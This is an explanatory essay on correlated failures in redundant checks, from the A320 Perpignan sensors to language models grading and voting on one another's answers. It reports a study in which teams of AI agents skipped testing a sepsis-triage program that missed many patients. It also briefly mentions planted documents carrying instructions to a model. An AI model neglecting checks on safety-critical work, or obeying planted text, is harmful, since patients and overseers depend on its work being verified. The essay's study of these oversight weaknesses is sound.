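The A320 at Perpignan had a source of data that conflicted with its frozen angle-of-attack sensors. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the two weights diverged, a "CHECK GW" (check gross weight) message appeared on a cockpit screen, but the crew did not notice it.

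The check works because in level flight the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight. At a fixed angle of attack and flap setting, lift is proportional to the square of the speed. If the aircraft slows to half its speed while a frozen sensor still shows the same angle, the calculated weight falls to a quarter. The aircraft cannot burn fuel fast enough to explain such a sudden drop. Water in the sensors does not affect the fuel calculation, so the two methods are unlikely to fail together.

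The weight could also have helped identify the faulty sensors. A computer could have calculated one weight from sensors 1 and 2 and another from sensor 3, then compared both with the weight from the fuel calculation. The weight from sensor 3 should have been much closer to the fuel-based one. This method works only if someone has entered the correct take-off weight, and a simple version also requires steady flight. The A320, however, only displayed a message to check the weight, so the pilots would have had to work out that the angle was wrong.

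Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft with a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. This can reveal two sensors with the same calibration error, which a comparison between them would miss. The test would probably not have helped at Perpignan, where the sensors still moved freely on the ground because the water had not yet frozen. In flight, software could compare each sensor with its own earlier readings. A vane that stays at exactly 4.2° while the aircraft slows from cruising speed to 99 knots is almost certainly stuck, even if the other vane gives the same reading.

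## Language models that check one another

Developers use a second language model to review an answer before anyone acts on it, to grade other models in tests, or to vote on a panel. The second model catches an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Most language models learn from much the same public text, so they may share errors, just as two sensors at Perpignan agreed because the same rinse had put water into both.

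Decades before language models existed, software engineers guarded against programming errors with N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. Two versions can also check each other. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Voting and mutual checking both assume that different programmers make different mistakes.

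### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

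Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

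About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, some programs checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and overlooked that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

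Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the problem was too small and the programming too casual. Their own study of six programs had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with their six, and prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA study in which a group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs, written by a method much like UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

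Voting still helped. The average program in the 1986 experiment failed about 700 times in a million, and the average vote among three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are more reliable than one good one, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in a paper also called *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that this holds "on average". Knight and Leveson objected to claims of extreme reliability based on an assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment can justify the assumption at such levels. Mobileye's argument for testing two perception systems separately has the same problem.

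### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

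The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this error.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. This result is weaker than it looks, because a single very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and almost any vote would overrule it. Shared errors remained, and nearly a third of the possible trios still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each.

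Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 contest-style programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

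### How often two models give the same wrong answer

If two models give different wrong answers to a question, comparing them still exposes an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The study used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

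On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. So if two models get the same 100 HELM questions wrong, comparing their answers will miss about 60 of the errors.

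Comparison with the random figures makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who misunderstand a question also tend to pick the same wrong option. But the reason for the agreement makes no difference to someone relying on the check.

Models agreed on more errors when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on more errors. On HELM, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than five. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using a checker from another company therefore doesn't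 guarantee that it will make different errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons: companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks.

Shared errors also distort the grades models give one another. A model that grades others by its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

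### Measuring similarity beyond accuracy

How often two models agree is a poor measure of their similarity, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

Suppose two models answer questions with n options each and are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂. If their answers are otherwise unrelated, they agree either because both are right or because both happen to choose the same wrong option:

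expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

The similarity score is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would be expected to agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of them. If they agree on 65%, their similarity is zero. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on 33% by chance, so agreeing on 65% would give them a similarity of 0.48. If the more accurate pair agreed on 80% of questions, its similarity would be 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie between two options counts differently from a confident choice.

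Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The link between similarity and marks held for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Stopping a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

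Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for checking strong models, because the models good enough to check them are also the most likely to share their errors. The researchers report this as a correlation and do not claim to know its cause.

### What another vote is worth

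A large panel might make up for some of this overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an endless supply of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

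The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentences and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the answers marked wrong are probably defensible readings. But on two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel.

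A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote among all 15 was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

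Choosing the right model for each question would avoid that problem, but no vote or selection among models' answers can be right when every model is wrong, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Of 330 competition mathematics problems, 17 (5.2%) were answered wrongly by all 67 models tested. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2.1%, so testing models in pairs can understate how often a whole panel fails. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a few may have had wrong answer keys. Chen also tried four ways of picking a model for each question from a smaller pool of 15, and none did much better than always using the best model.

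The number of shared errors depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim, using a more general form of the formula for two checks that fail together. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is again the correlation between their errors, the rate is

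p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models will then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the shared errors to 8.2%. If each model accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

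Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models when they used a small classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. Diversity matters more for models that rarely err, because most of the errors they share then come from correlation. The same is true of any pair of reliable checks.

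### Checks outside any model

Some errors can be detected without a second model. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about each claim and, separately, about its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so this test needs no answer key. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent. If two models both accept 10 false claims in 100 and contradict themselves on six of them, the test catches those six, but the other four look the same as correct answers.

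A check can catch a consistent error only if it uses information from outside the model. Several sources can provide this information, and they are useful for verifying quite different things.

| Source | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Database | That a name, number or date matches the record | That the record is right and current |
| Retrieved document | That somebody has published the claim | That the document is accurate, current and honest |
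| Program run | That the code gives the expected result for the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs, or that the expected result is right |
| Proof checker | That every step follows from the stated assumptions | That the statement proved is the one somebody needed |

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. It is the strictest of these checks, because it rejects an invalid step even when every language model shares the misconception behind it. Its weak point is the statement being proved, which may omit a requirement. For example, a model might prove that its sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, since an empty list is never out of order. The statement also has to require that the returned list contains everything in the original.

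Adding more models would not necessarily reveal the omission. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an ensemble of any size checks the work against a specification that it did not write and must take as given. If the specification is wrong, the program, its proof and all the reviews can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

Running a program provides evidence that doesn't come from a model, but only about the inputs tested. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 random tests, and 21 of them later failed. A program that fails on 419 cases in a million still has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Tests aimed at flat triangles would have found the circle error almost at once, but whoever writes the tests has to think of including them. If the model that wrote the code also works out the expected results, it may put the same mistake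 into both.

For questions of fact, the usual outside source is a document the system retrieves for the model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding in such documents, not from consensus. A retrieved statute doesn't depend on the model's memory, much as a map doesn't depend on what the camera detects. Like a map, it can also be out of date. A repealed law is as clearly written as its replacement, so a model that quotes it accurately will be confidently wrong. The check therefore has to include the document's date and publisher.

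Someone can also plant a false document, which resembles tampering with the stored map. The text may contain instructions to the model, like the roadside placards with instructions for a driving model to proceed. A second document helps only if it has a separate origin, because ten web pages that copied the same error count as only one source.

Retrieval can also prevent one model from catching another's errors if both rely on the same document. Suppose two models answering from memory are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are then wrong on 3.7% of the questions. If both instead faithfully follow the same document, which is wrong on 2% of the questions, their shared errors fall to 2%, but the second model no longer catches any errors because all the remaining ones come from the document. The checker would do better to use a different source.

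In most such systems, a model also has to decide whether the document supports the claim. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a court ruling or that a figure matches a table, but it can't easily tell whether the ruling applies to the case at hand.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A good check helps only if someone carries it out. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The researchers ran the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

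In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to either miss more cases or exceed the budget.

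With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 35 and 36 points for the next two, and five points or less for the other two. But capability did not predict the gap in general. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

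The teams' agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. This was not simply a decision to save money. Each programmer kept to the part that the manager had assigned. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will help. In a statistical analysis across the five models, the differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

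The researchers then tried to restore the missing check. The table gives the estimated effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Change in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points |
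| Team with both the document and the lead | +31.8 points |

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, and wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Naming a lead without writing down the requirements helped unevenly, with weaker results on two of the models. The written requirements hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but they seem to have made agents more cautious in writing their own parts, which may be why the two measures worked better together.

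The lead ran on the same model as the other reviewers, so it was no more independent than they were. But it was responsible for looking at the whole and had the authority to act on what it found. At Perpignan, by contrast, the computers had evidence that the sensors were wrong but only displayed a message, which nobody acted on.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. They also used a Claude model to read the agents' records and decide which agent had tested, noticed or fixed what. They gave it the outcome of each run beforehand, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The sepsis scores are more reliable because they come from comparing the program's decisions with the known diagnoses of 100 patients.
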